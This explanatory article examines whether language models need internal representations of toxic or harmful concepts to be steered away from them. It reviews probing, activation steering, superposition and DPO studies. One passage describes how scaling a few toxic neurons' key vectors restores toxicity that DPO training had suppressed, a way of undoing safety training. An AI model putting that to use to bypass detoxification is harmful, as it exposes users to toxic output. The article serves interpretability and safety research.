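# Do language models need internal representations of harmful concepts to be steered away from them?

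## The claim, and how probing and steering work

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Developers first pretrain the network on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, adjusting its weights so that it predicts them better. In post-training, they shape the model further, for instance by fine-tuning it on example conversations or training it towards answers that people prefer. Web text contains insults, lies and instructions for crimes, and developers can deal with these at either stage. Pretraining filtering removes harmful documents or tokens before the network learns from them. Most frontier laboratories do some filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Remedies applied after pretraining all push the trained model away from harmful output.

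Some researchers suspect that filtering toxic text out of a model's training data makes later attempts to steer the model away from toxicity less effective. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about a billion weights on C4, a web corpus with most of the offensive material filtered out. They then gave it a written instruction that began "Ensure all outputs are respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". The toxicity score of its output fell from 41 to 32 out of 100 on one set of test prompts, but only from 31.15 to 31.00 on another. A sister model that had also trained on posts from the forum 4chan responded much more strongly to the same instruction, which suggests that the first model's small size and lack of training in following instructions don't fully explain its weak response.

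The worry has other sources besides that experiment. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites two studies in which reducing undesired content in pretraining made it harder to get the model to refuse correctly later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out biological-weapons knowledge, reports a speculation by Maini and colleagues that models sometimes need to "understand" harmful behaviours to resist them. "Understand" is vague, but we can test whether a model needs an internal representation of a harmful concept before anyone can steer it away from that concept, and ask what the answer means for the choice of training text.

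### Activations, directions and probes

As a text runs through a language model, the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with a thousand or more entries. Every layer takes in this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of attention) + (output of the feed-forward block)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The attention part consists of parallel units called attention heads, which move information between token positions. All these intermediate numbers are activations, which change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

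An internal representation of a concept is a pattern in the activations that carries information about the concept and that an experimenter can read out or change. Much of the research assumes that this pattern is a direction, a vector v in the space of activations, and that the projection of an activation onto v approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks. They find good support for the weak form of the hypothesis, which covers only some concepts, and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong form, which covers all of them. They also warn that a direction that can be used to read out or change a concept may not be its only representation, since a network may encode the same concept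 in several layers and shapes at once.

The usual instrument for finding a representation is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for toxicity, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled sentences through the model, half of them toxic, and records the activations at some layer. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that

probability of "toxic" = sigmoid(w·h + b)

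comes out high for the toxic sentences and low for the others, where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The last step is to test the probe on sentences held back from the fitting. With balanced classes, guessing gives 50%. A higher score means that the activations contain something from which a linear classifier can tell the two kinds of text apart.

A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising the labels. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and a control task, in which the researcher retrains the probe on randomly assigned labels. Only the margin by which the original probe's score exceeds the control score counts as evidence about the representation.

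### Finding a direction and pushing along it

There are two common ways to get a direction. The first, the difference of means, subtracts the average activation over the harmless sentences from the average over the toxic ones. If the toxic average is (2.6, 2.3) and the harmless average is (2.0, 1.5), the difference is (0.6, 0.8). The second is to train a probe and use its weight vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. The two methods can give different directions for the same data.

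Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic, though real activations have many more dimensions. Let the activation be h = (2, 1) and the toxicity direction be v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of h onto v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Steering with α = −1.5 gives a new activation of (2, 1) − (0.9, 1.2) = (1.1, −0.2), and its projection is 1.1 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.5. Steering has lowered the toxicity reading from 2.0 to 0.5 without changing the part of h at right angles to v.

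The intervention may also change the readings of other concepts. Suppose the same network encodes a harmless concept, such as medical vocabulary, along the direction (1, 0). Its reading falls from 2 to 1.1 after the intervention, although nobody intended to change it. The two directions overlap (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6), so a push along one changes the reading along the other. Such overlap is common because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Much of the case for exposing models to harmful text depends on whether exposure reduces this overlap.

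The choice of α matters for the same reason. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified model mathematically and found that as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than the target tokens, which leaves a useful middle range. Beyond that range, probability concentrates on a handful of tokens. They also cite an earlier observation that strong steering can sometimes hurt a model about as much as halving its pretraining computation.

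One steering method recurs throughout this literature. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced it two years before the toxicity experiment, with the same first author. Inference-time intervention, or ITI, restricts steering to a small number of attention heads:

1. Train one probe for each attention head in the model.
2. Rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes on held-out examples, and keep the best K.
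3. For each of these heads, find a direction θ, and measure the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along it.
4. During generation, add ασθ to the output of each selected head, and repeat this for every new token.

Multiplying by σ scales the push to the head's natural variation. Only selected heads are changed, to limit damage, because most heads carry little information about the concept and disturbing them would gain nothing. The values chosen in the 2023 experiments, which used truthfulness as the concept and LLaMA-7B as the model, were K = 48 and α = 15. A probe on the best single head reached 83.3% accuracy, while probes on many others did no better than chance.

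The 2023 paper also compared steering directions, using the best strength for each. The score combined how often the answers were true with how often they were informative. The unsteered model scored 30.5%, compared with 31.2% for a random direction, 34.8% for the probe's weights and 42.3% for the difference of means. Because a push of comparable size in a random direction barely changed the score, the larger gains did not come merely from disturbing the network.

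### Information that is present and information the model uses

In the two-dimensional example, a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) and constant −1 gives a 73% probability of toxicity before steering and 38% after. Arithmetic guarantees this change because the intervention moved h along the direction the probe measures. The change doesn't imply that the model would write anything different.

A good probe result shows that information about a concept is present in the activations. A steering result is evidence that something along the steered direction affects the output. Barez and colleagues stress that a good probe result does not imply such an effect, because later layers may never use the information, or the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the concept, as swearwords accompany toxicity. For LLaMA-7B, the 2023 ITI paper found a gap of about 40 percentage points between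 how well a probe could tell true answers from false ones and how often the model generated true answers.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which of the features used by a truth probe also affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false verdicts on factual statements, and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into thousands of separate features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's choice between "True" and "False" flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only features did have a large effect on the probe's output, as the arithmetic would suggest. In a medical setting, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream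 Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation across individual cases between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

Negative results can also mislead. A weak probe may miss information that a better one would find. Amnesic probing removes the projection onto a probe's direction and then checks whether behaviour changes. In the worked example, it would subtract 2v and leave a reading of zero. If behaviour does not change, the network may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

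Steering also has limits as a test. Barez and colleagues point out that it can alter several features at once or produce the desired behaviour by an unintended route. Successful steering therefore does not prove that the model had a distinct representation of toxicity that steering turned down. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading out a concept and steering along it together make a stricter test than either does alone. The same standard should apply to harmful concepts.

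### How the experiments measure harm and damage

Most of the toxicity experiments draw on two collections of text. One is *RealToxicityPrompts*, for which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cut 100,000 sentences from the web in half and kept the first halves as prompts, to see how models would complete them. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic. Even for the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of them when it completed each one 25 times.

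Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign. About 98% contain no slur or swearword, so a list of bad words is little help in sorting them. Researchers test whether a model or a probe can tell the toxic statements from the benign ones, and they also use the statements as prompts and score what the model writes next. A model can get better at telling the statements apart while its own continuations become more toxic.

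The scores for generated text usually come from Perspective API, an automatic classifier run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The classifier returns a number from 0 to 1, which Gehman and colleagues read as a probability and other papers multiply by 100. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgement on 100 texts generated by GPT-2 and found 80% agreement. They also note that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African American English. Hartvigsen and colleagues show that Perspective also rates some veiled insults as neutral, so a low score on ToxiGen prompts may partly reflect what the classifier misses. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which no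 one will be able to repeat these measurements.

For deliberate misuse, the standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. A judge, often another language model, decides which answers are harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that rates from different studies are often not comparable because the studies differ in their prompts, their judges and the number of attempts they allow. The difference between a rate of 40% in one paper and 60% in another may therefore mean nothing, though a difference between two models tested with the same attack and judge can still be informative.

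Finally, a steered model must remain useful, since a model that outputs only gibberish is non-toxic but useless. Researchers commonly check this with cross-entropy loss on ordinary text, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Lower loss is better. When Li and colleagues applied ITI at three increasing strengths to the C4 model from the opening example, its ToxiGen score fell from 41.4 to 36.3, 28.3 and 19.8, while its loss rose from 2.60 to 2.63, 2.72 and 2.88. In natural logarithms, the rise from 2.60 to 2.88 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from about 7.4% to 5.6%. However, loss can miss damage to a particular skill.

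### Three versions of the claim

The strict version of the claim is that steering is impossible without a representation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) states that if a concept is not yet represented in the residual stream, "no steering method can work, regardless of technique". This statement is part of a proposed framework, which Billa tested mainly on factual concepts such as continents and odd or even numbers. The claim concerns interventions on activations. A filter that stops a model from printing swearwords, one of the methods Gehman and colleagues tried, needs no internal representation.

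A concept that no probe can find, linear or otherwise, and that no direction can control would support the strict version. Reliable steering in a model whose activations show no trace of the concept would count against it, provided the steering worked clearly better than a push in a random direction. But it is hard to show that a concept is absent, and the C4 model does not qualify because its corpus still contained some toxic text. Treating every steering success as proof that a representation must have been there would make the strict version impossible to refute.

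According to the *graded* version, pretraining on more text that shows a concept gives cleaner directions and steering that incurs less loss. This version is much easier to test. Researchers can train several models that differ only in how much harmful text they have seen, then compare the accuracy of their probes, the overlap between directions, and the loss each model incurs for the same reduction in toxicity. The graded version predicts that these measures improve steadily with more harmful text, at least up to a point. If they stay flat, or if a tiny amount of such text works as well as a large amount, the graded version is wrong or unimportant.

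The *practical* version is that developers should leave harmful text in the training data. It needs far more support than the other two, because testing it requires comparing finished models under realistic use and attack, and because developers could also rewrite or label harmful documents instead of removing them or leaving them unchanged. The claim gains support if models trained on the raw text end up safer than models trained on filtered, rewritten or labelled text, with a similar loss of ability, and loses support if any of those alternatives does as well.

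The answer may also depend on the type of harm. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering gave durable protection against unwanted biological knowledge, and contrasts this with toxicity, where it did not. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) similarly describes emerging evidence that removing data works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text. Removing a tendency to be rude from a model is different from removing precise laboratory facts. Li and colleagues call the selection of pretraining data an empirical question.

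Accepting one version of the claim doesn't require accepting the next. The strict version could be true and the graded one false if the traces of toxicity that survive any filter are enough for the model to learn a usable direction. Even if the graded version is true, the advice could still be bad. The base model might become more dangerous faster than it becomes easier to steer, or a textbook passage explaining why a slur is hateful might teach the concept as well as many posts that use it.

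## Why exposure should give cleaner directions: toy models and frequency counts

The graded version of the claim needs a mechanism to explain why a concept's direction should become cleaner when the training text contains more of the concept. Li and colleagues take theirs from research on superposition. By this argument, a network with more features than dimensions has to let their directions overlap, and the directions of rare features overlap most with others. A feature here is any property of the input that the activations encode, such as "this token is a comma" or "this sentence insults someone".

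### How rare features lose their directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the problem in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

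h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x' and x, giving more weight to features the researchers marked as important.

When many features are active at once, the trained network keeps the m most important ones at right angles to each other and drops the rest. When features are mostly inactive, it keeps more than m of them, at overlapping angles. An example with two features in one dimension shows why this reduces errors. The first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1. If only the first is active, the reading for the second is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the restored list is correct. Restoration fails only when both are active. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on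 0.25% of inputs, whereas dropping the second feature would cause an error on 5%.

With more features, some directions have to meet at less than a right angle, and a feature's reading then rises a little whenever a neighbour is active. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A negative b can cancel small false readings. But a feature's direction is useful only when that feature is active, and the false readings occur whenever its neighbours are active, so giving a rare feature a direction brings little benefit and frequent interference.

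Elhage and colleagues showed this with a toy model that had five features in two dimensions. When each feature was active on 5% of inputs, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. They then made one feature rarer, and the other directions moved closer to it. Below a certain frequency, the rare feature's vector abruptly shrank to zero, leaving it with no direction, and the other four formed two opposite pairs. When they made the feature more frequent instead, its neighbours moved away. They caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

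*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) trained a similar network on features whose frequency fell with rank, roughly as word frequencies do in a language. With strong weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero, the network represented mainly the most frequent features. With the setting modified to push each vector towards length 1, nearly all features received a direction, but the frequent ones tended to have cleaner directions, with longer vectors and smaller overlaps.

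Too few dimensions, as well as too little exposure, can leave a feature without a direction. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that in narrow networks some features ended up with vectors of almost no length, even though all features were equally frequent. In wide networks every feature had a direction.

### Entanglement and its lower limit

To compare features, Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

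E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Each direction v has length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. Li and colleagues take the absolute value because moving along one direction also means moving backward along its opposite, so the two are as hard to change separately as two that coincide.

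Suppose a developer removes 1.5 units along the toxicity direction, and the nearest direction encodes informal style. If the cosine between them is 0.8, the component along the style direction falls by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 units, and the text may become more formal as well as less toxic. With a cosine of 0.2, that component falls by only 0.3 units.

A developer who knows about the style direction can choose a push that leaves style alone, but that push has to be longer. Lowering toxicity by 1.5 units without changing style requires a push of length 1.5/√(1 − 0.8²) = 2.5 in the first case and 1.5/√(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 1.53 in the second. Longer pushes risk more damage elsewhere, so the overlap makes steering riskier even when the developer corrects for it.

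Some overlap is unavoidable when N features share M dimensions and N is larger than M. The Welch bound, a result from signal theory, sets a floor under the largest overlap:

largest |v_i · v_j| ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For 12 features in 4 dimensions this gives √(8/44) ≈ 0.43. Only a perfectly even arrangement reaches the floor, and Liu and colleagues note that such an arrangement can exist only if N is at most M(M + 1)/2, which is 10 for four dimensions. Twelve directions therefore can't reach 0.43, but the four coordinate axes together with the eight directions (1, ±1, ±1, ±1)/2 get close, with a largest overlap of exactly 0.5.

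The bound applies to the most entangled pair, so a single feature can fall well below it. A feature with a dimension to itself could have an entanglement of 0, but the other eleven would then share three dimensions, and their bound would rise to 0.52. In a network this crowded, a cleaner direction for toxicity means more overlap among other features.

### The Markov-chain experiment

Li and colleagues then tested whether exposure lowers entanglement in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They generated its training data with three cyclic Markov chains, which are simple rules for producing sequences. All three chains used the same four symbols, but each had its own rule for which symbol comes next. One chain might run A, B, C, D and back to A, while another runs A, C, B, D and back to A. Each chain yields four sequences, one for each starting symbol, and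 Li and colleagues counted each of the twelve sequences as a feature.

The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of only four dimensions, so the twelve features had to overlap. Li and colleagues picked one chain as the underrepresented one and built datasets that varied how much data it supplied relative to the other two. They trained the network on each dataset with ten different random seeds. To find the directions, they trained probes to recognise each combination of feature and last token, then averaged the results over the tokens.

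The underrepresented features were most entangled when their chain supplied little data. As the chain supplied more, their entanglement fell toward the average for the other features. This agrees with the pentagon experiment and extends the finding to a network that predicts sequences, which is closer to what a language model does.

Entanglement fell only to an average of about 0.8 for the well-sampled features, far above the 0.5 that a good arrangement would allow. Twelve directions drawn at random in four dimensions would average about 0.84, so even with plentiful data the features were hardly better separated than they would be by chance. Removing 1.5 units along one feature's direction would still shift its nearest neighbour by 1.2. The experiment shows that scarce data make overlap worse, but it gives little support to the idea that plentiful data make a direction clean.

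Four dimensions is also an unusually tight space. Among a million random directions in 1,024 dimensions, a typical direction's largest overlap with any other would be only about 0.15. Liu and colleagues found that four families of open language models matched their toy model's prediction that squared overlaps shrink in inverse proportion to the network's width. But they treated tokens as the features, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, so their result doesn't cover a concept such as toxicity. If lack of space were the only cause of overlap, a real language model would have room for a fairly clean toxicity direction even when toxic text is rare. Training may not use that room, and a four-dimensional network is a poor test of whether it does.

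### Counting facts in the training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied full-size models in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, comparing how often facts occur in the pretraining data with how the trained models encode them. They investigated when linear representations arise, whereas earlier studies had mostly collected examples for and against such representations, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

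The facts belong to relations such as "plays the instrument", which links subjects (Miles Davis) to objects (trumpet). Let s be the model's activation vector for the subject and o the later vector from which it predicts the object. The relation is linear if a single matrix W and a single vector b give

o ≈ Ws + b

for nearly all the pairs in the relation. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples for each of 25 factual relations, among them capital cities and people's mothers.

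Their main score, called causality, measures how often the equation can be used to change the model's answer. To change the answer from "trumpet" to "piano", a researcher runs the equation backwards to find the change needed in s, makes that change and checks whether the model answers "piano". A score of 0.9 means that nine in ten such edits succeed. Causality is therefore closer to a measure of steering than probe accuracy is, though each edit swaps one fact for another and doesn't change the model's general behaviour.

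Merullo and colleagues counted how often each subject and its object occurred together in the training data, and averaged the counts within each relation. The average correlated strongly with causality (r = 0.82), and relations above a certain count were very likely to have a high causality score. This was already true after 41 billion tokens of training, so a frequent relation could score highly before the model became generally capable.

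| Model | Training corpus | Average co-occurrences at which mean causality exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | The Pile | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | 4,447 |

Within the OLMo family, the smaller model needed 2.2 times as many co-occurrences as the larger one. If that pattern holds more widely, larger models need less exposure to form a usable representation, and experiments on models with a billion weights will overstate how much filtering harms larger ones. But two models from different releases are weak evidence for a trend. GPT-J has the lowest threshold of the three, but it was trained on a different corpus, and Merullo and colleagues had to use a different counting method for that corpus, so we can't separate the effect of its size from the effect of its data.

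Merullo and colleagues could also use the presence or absence of linear structure to estimate roughly how often a fact had occurred in the training data. They estimated 57,867 co-occurrences of Emma Watson and Brown University, where the true count was 80,660. For Nvidia and its chief executive Jensen Huang, they estimated 575, where the true count was 1,603.

Still, this is a correlation. Merullo and colleagues did not change any model's training data, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are or how uniformly they are worded. Li and colleagues did change the data, for both the toy network and language models with a billion weights, but they measured entanglement only in the toy network. So neither study shows that adding text about a concept to a language model's training data makes that concept's direction overlap less with others.

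*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) also found a link with frequency, using sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. Whether an autoencoder had a feature for a concept depended closely on how common the concept was in the training data, and larger autoencoders had features for rarer concepts. But the autoencoders had trained on a mixture of text very similar to the language model's own, so a rare concept may lack a feature because the autoencoder saw too little of it, even if the language model represents it well.

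### From facts to toxicity

Li and colleagues present the last step of their argument as a hypothesis. A filtered corpus such as C4 contains little toxic text, so the direction for toxicity may overlap with the directions for more common, unrelated concepts, and strong steering would then damage the model. But a feature in the toy experiment is a fixed sequence of tokens, while toxicity depends on the tone, the target and the speaker, so the same word can be an insult in one sentence and a quotation in another.

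Merullo and colleagues limited their study to facts partly because facts are easier to count. They note that a model may associate pilots with men, but that this association does not map "pilot" to "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris". The relations they left out, such as gender stereotypes, are the closest to the harmful concepts discussed here.

It is also unclear what to count. If only one token in 10,000 belonged to a toxic sentence, a corpus of 20 billion tokens would still contain two million of them. If the threshold for toxicity were similar to that for a fact, a filtered corpus could easily exceed it, and adding more toxic text would help little. But a concept with so many forms may need far more examples than a single fact, so the co-occurrence thresholds for facts can't establish whether a filtered corpus contains enough toxic text.

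*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared when models acquire various concepts with how often the concepts' names appear in the training data, and found no correlation across 1,270 metrics. Models acquired some concepts far earlier than the frequency of their names would predict, and acquired others, such as "active voice", late even though their names are common. This is evidence against a simple rule that more exposure means earlier learning. But it is weak evidence against Li and colleagues, because a forum can be full of insults and almost never contain the word "toxicity".

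A more serious difficulty is that some overlap is useful. The standard picture treats interference as noise, which is reasonable when features occur independently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained compressing networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text. The direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", and the overlap improved the result because the presence of one word is evidence for the other. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words helped the network recover that word, which was almost impossible to recover on its own. Such overlap was especially common in networks with few dimensions and in those trained with weight decay.

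Insults and informal style also occur together in training text. If that is why their directions overlap, more text with the same pattern won't separate them. A large batch of posts from one rowdy forum could even increase the overlap, since nearly every toxic example in it would also be informal. Hateful formal prose and slang without insults would be most likely to separate the two, so the variety of the exposure would matter more than the amount. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks placed correlated features at right angles when there was enough room, so a wide model might avoid the problem, but Prieto and colleagues' results on real text make that less certain.

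Directions can also look entangled without superposition. Suppose a two-dimensional network represents toxicity along (1, 0) and informal style along (0, 1), and the toxic sentences in a researcher's dataset are on average 1 unit more toxic and 0.75 units more informal than the harmless ones. The difference of means is (1, 0.75), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1, and its cosine with the style direction is 0.6. The network represents the two features orthogonally, so the overlap comes entirely from the choice of sentences. Matching the two sets for informality would reduce the cosine to 0.

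This matters for repeating the toy measurement in a language model, where the true features are unknown and every direction comes from labelled examples. Li and colleagues did not try this in their Olmo-1B models, but measured the accuracy of toxicity probes instead. Accuracy was higher on average in the model trained with 4chan posts, which is evidence of a better linear representation, but a probe can be accurate even if its direction overlaps heavily with others.

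Probe accuracy has a similar weakness. In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace computed directions for seven kinds of harmful request at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. They scored each direction by how reliably it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores were around 0.9 or higher even near the start, when the network had learned almost nothing, because particular words distinguished the harmful prompts. With reworded test prompts, scores were only about 0.6 to 0.8 early in training and rose gradually as it continued.

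That rise is what one would expect if exposure improves a representation, although the model was learning everything else at the same time. The overlaps between the seven directions, by contrast, changed most early in pretraining and then stayed broadly stable. After hundreds of thousands of further training steps, the directions for violence, financial crime and drug-related requests were still close together in the finished model, perhaps because the requests themselves have a lot in common.

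## Toxicity and social-bias directions found in trained models

Researchers have found directions for toxicity, harmfulness and gender in many trained language models, and steering along these directions changes what the models write. All the models in this section were trained on ordinary text, much of it from the web, that included insults and stereotypes. Their results can show that such training is enough to produce a usable direction, but not that it is necessary, because none of the studies includes an otherwise identical model that never saw the harmful text. The studies are more informative about how a model uses a harmful concept once it has one, and about whether training the model to behave better removes the concept.

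### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced toxicity through GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. They concentrated on the feed-forward blocks, also called MLP layers. Each block has 4,096 neurons, and its output is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

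The key vector kᵢ determines which activations x switch neuron i on. The neuron then adds the value vector vᵢ to the residual stream. The function f passes large positive numbers through and turns negative ones into values close to zero.

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic, and it reached 94% accuracy. Most of those comments are harmless, so labelling every comment "non-toxic" would also score well, and the accuracy alone is weak evidence that the probe detects toxicity. They then searched the model's weights for the value vectors closest in direction to the probe, kept 128 of about 98,000, and computed which tokens each one makes more likely. One promotes swearwords, another "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

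Next they subtracted these directions from GPT-2's last layer while it completed 1,199 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that elicit extremely toxic text. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single value vector lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, rose from 21.7 to 23.6 with the probe's direction and to 23.3 with the value vector. So GPT-2 had a direction for toxicity that experimenters could use both to detect toxic text and to reduce it.

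Lee and colleagues then reduced toxicity by training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not. It compares the probability of each continuation under the model in training with its probability under a frozen copy of the original:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log P − β log N)

Here P is the ratio of new to old probability for the preferred continuation, N is the same ratio for the other continuation, and β sets how strongly the loss depends on these ratios. If training doubles the probability of the polite continuation and halves that of the toxic one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia prompts and used their own probe to steer GPT-2 towards the toxic versions. After DPO, the toxicity score was 0.208 and the perplexity was 23.3.

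DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic value vectors were still there but were less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, so the activations matched the toxic neurons' key vectors less closely. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. They added Llama2-7b to the published version of the study.

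To test this account, they multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, and perplexity stayed the same. Bias terms aside, k · x and 10k · x are positive for exactly the same x, so the neurons switch on for the same inputs as before but at least ten times as strongly. This seems slightly different from their description, which is that scaling enlarges the region of activations that triggers the toxic vectors. DPO had probably reduced these neurons' activation without eliminating it. The test doesn't prove that DPO worked by reducing it, since amplifying a vector that promotes swearwords could make a model swear regardless of how it was trained.

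### Small shifts across the whole network

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They used activation patching, which replaces chosen activations in one version of a model with those from another. They set the 256 neurons best aligned with a toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO and left the rest of the original model unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by quieting toxic neurons, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

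The remainder came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. In each model, the output of 52% to 58% of the neurons shifted away from the toxicity direction and the rest shifted towards it, so the net reduction was modest. Some of the neurons that reduced toxicity were "anti-toxic", with value vectors pointing away from the probe direction, and DPO made them more active. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the changes that reduced toxicity, it fell more than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in the other two models.

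They then imitated DPO without training. They picked the 55% of neurons best aligned with the toxicity direction or its opposite, and raised or lowered each one's activation by 1%, depending on which way its value vector pointed. The table gives average toxicity scores on the 1,199 prompts. These scores come from a different classifier, Detoxify, so they aren't comparable with those from the 2024 experiment.

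| Change to the model | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons set to their post-DPO activations | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Probe direction subtracted at the last layer | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 1% change to 55% of neurons, direction from a probe | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |
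| The same, direction from ten words | 0.282 | 0.318 | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The edit matched or beat DPO in every model, although the size of its side effects depends on the measure. In Llama, DPO raised log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, while the edit raised it only to 1.96. But the edit lowered the overlap score between Llama's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO lowered it only to 0.221.

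The direction in the last row of the table bears most directly on the exposure argument. Yang and colleagues averaged the model's input vectors for five swearwords and subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". They used no labelled comments, yet the edit removed about half the toxicity in Gemma and Mistral. On these prompts, the toxicity direction therefore seems to be largely a direction for swearing. Novels and film reviews also contain swearwords, so a model trained on a filtered corpus might well have a similar direction, though Yang and colleagues had no such model to test. The result is less informative about the kind of veiled hostility found in ToxiGen.

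Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, also found that toxicity is not confined to a few neurons. Switching off the 500 most toxic value vectors reduced toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. The remaining vectors can compensate because a "non-toxic" vector with a negative activation adds its opposite to the residual stream, and that opposite may promote swearwords.

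So Duan and colleagues removed a set of directions from every layer at once. They ran 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, extracted the main directions of difference at each layer, and kept those whose top tokens included many words from a list of bad words. They combined these into one subspace and removed it from the feed-forward weights:

W' = (I − P)W

P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the toxic subspace, so the edited blocks can no longer write anything into that subspace. In Qwen3-8B, the toxicity score fell from 0.452 to 0.253, while perplexity rose from 10.6 to 11.4. Removing a random subspace of the same size left toxicity at 0.462 and raised perplexity further, to 13.8, so the reduction in toxicity depends on which directions are removed. The 2024 experiment did not report this control for its subtractions.

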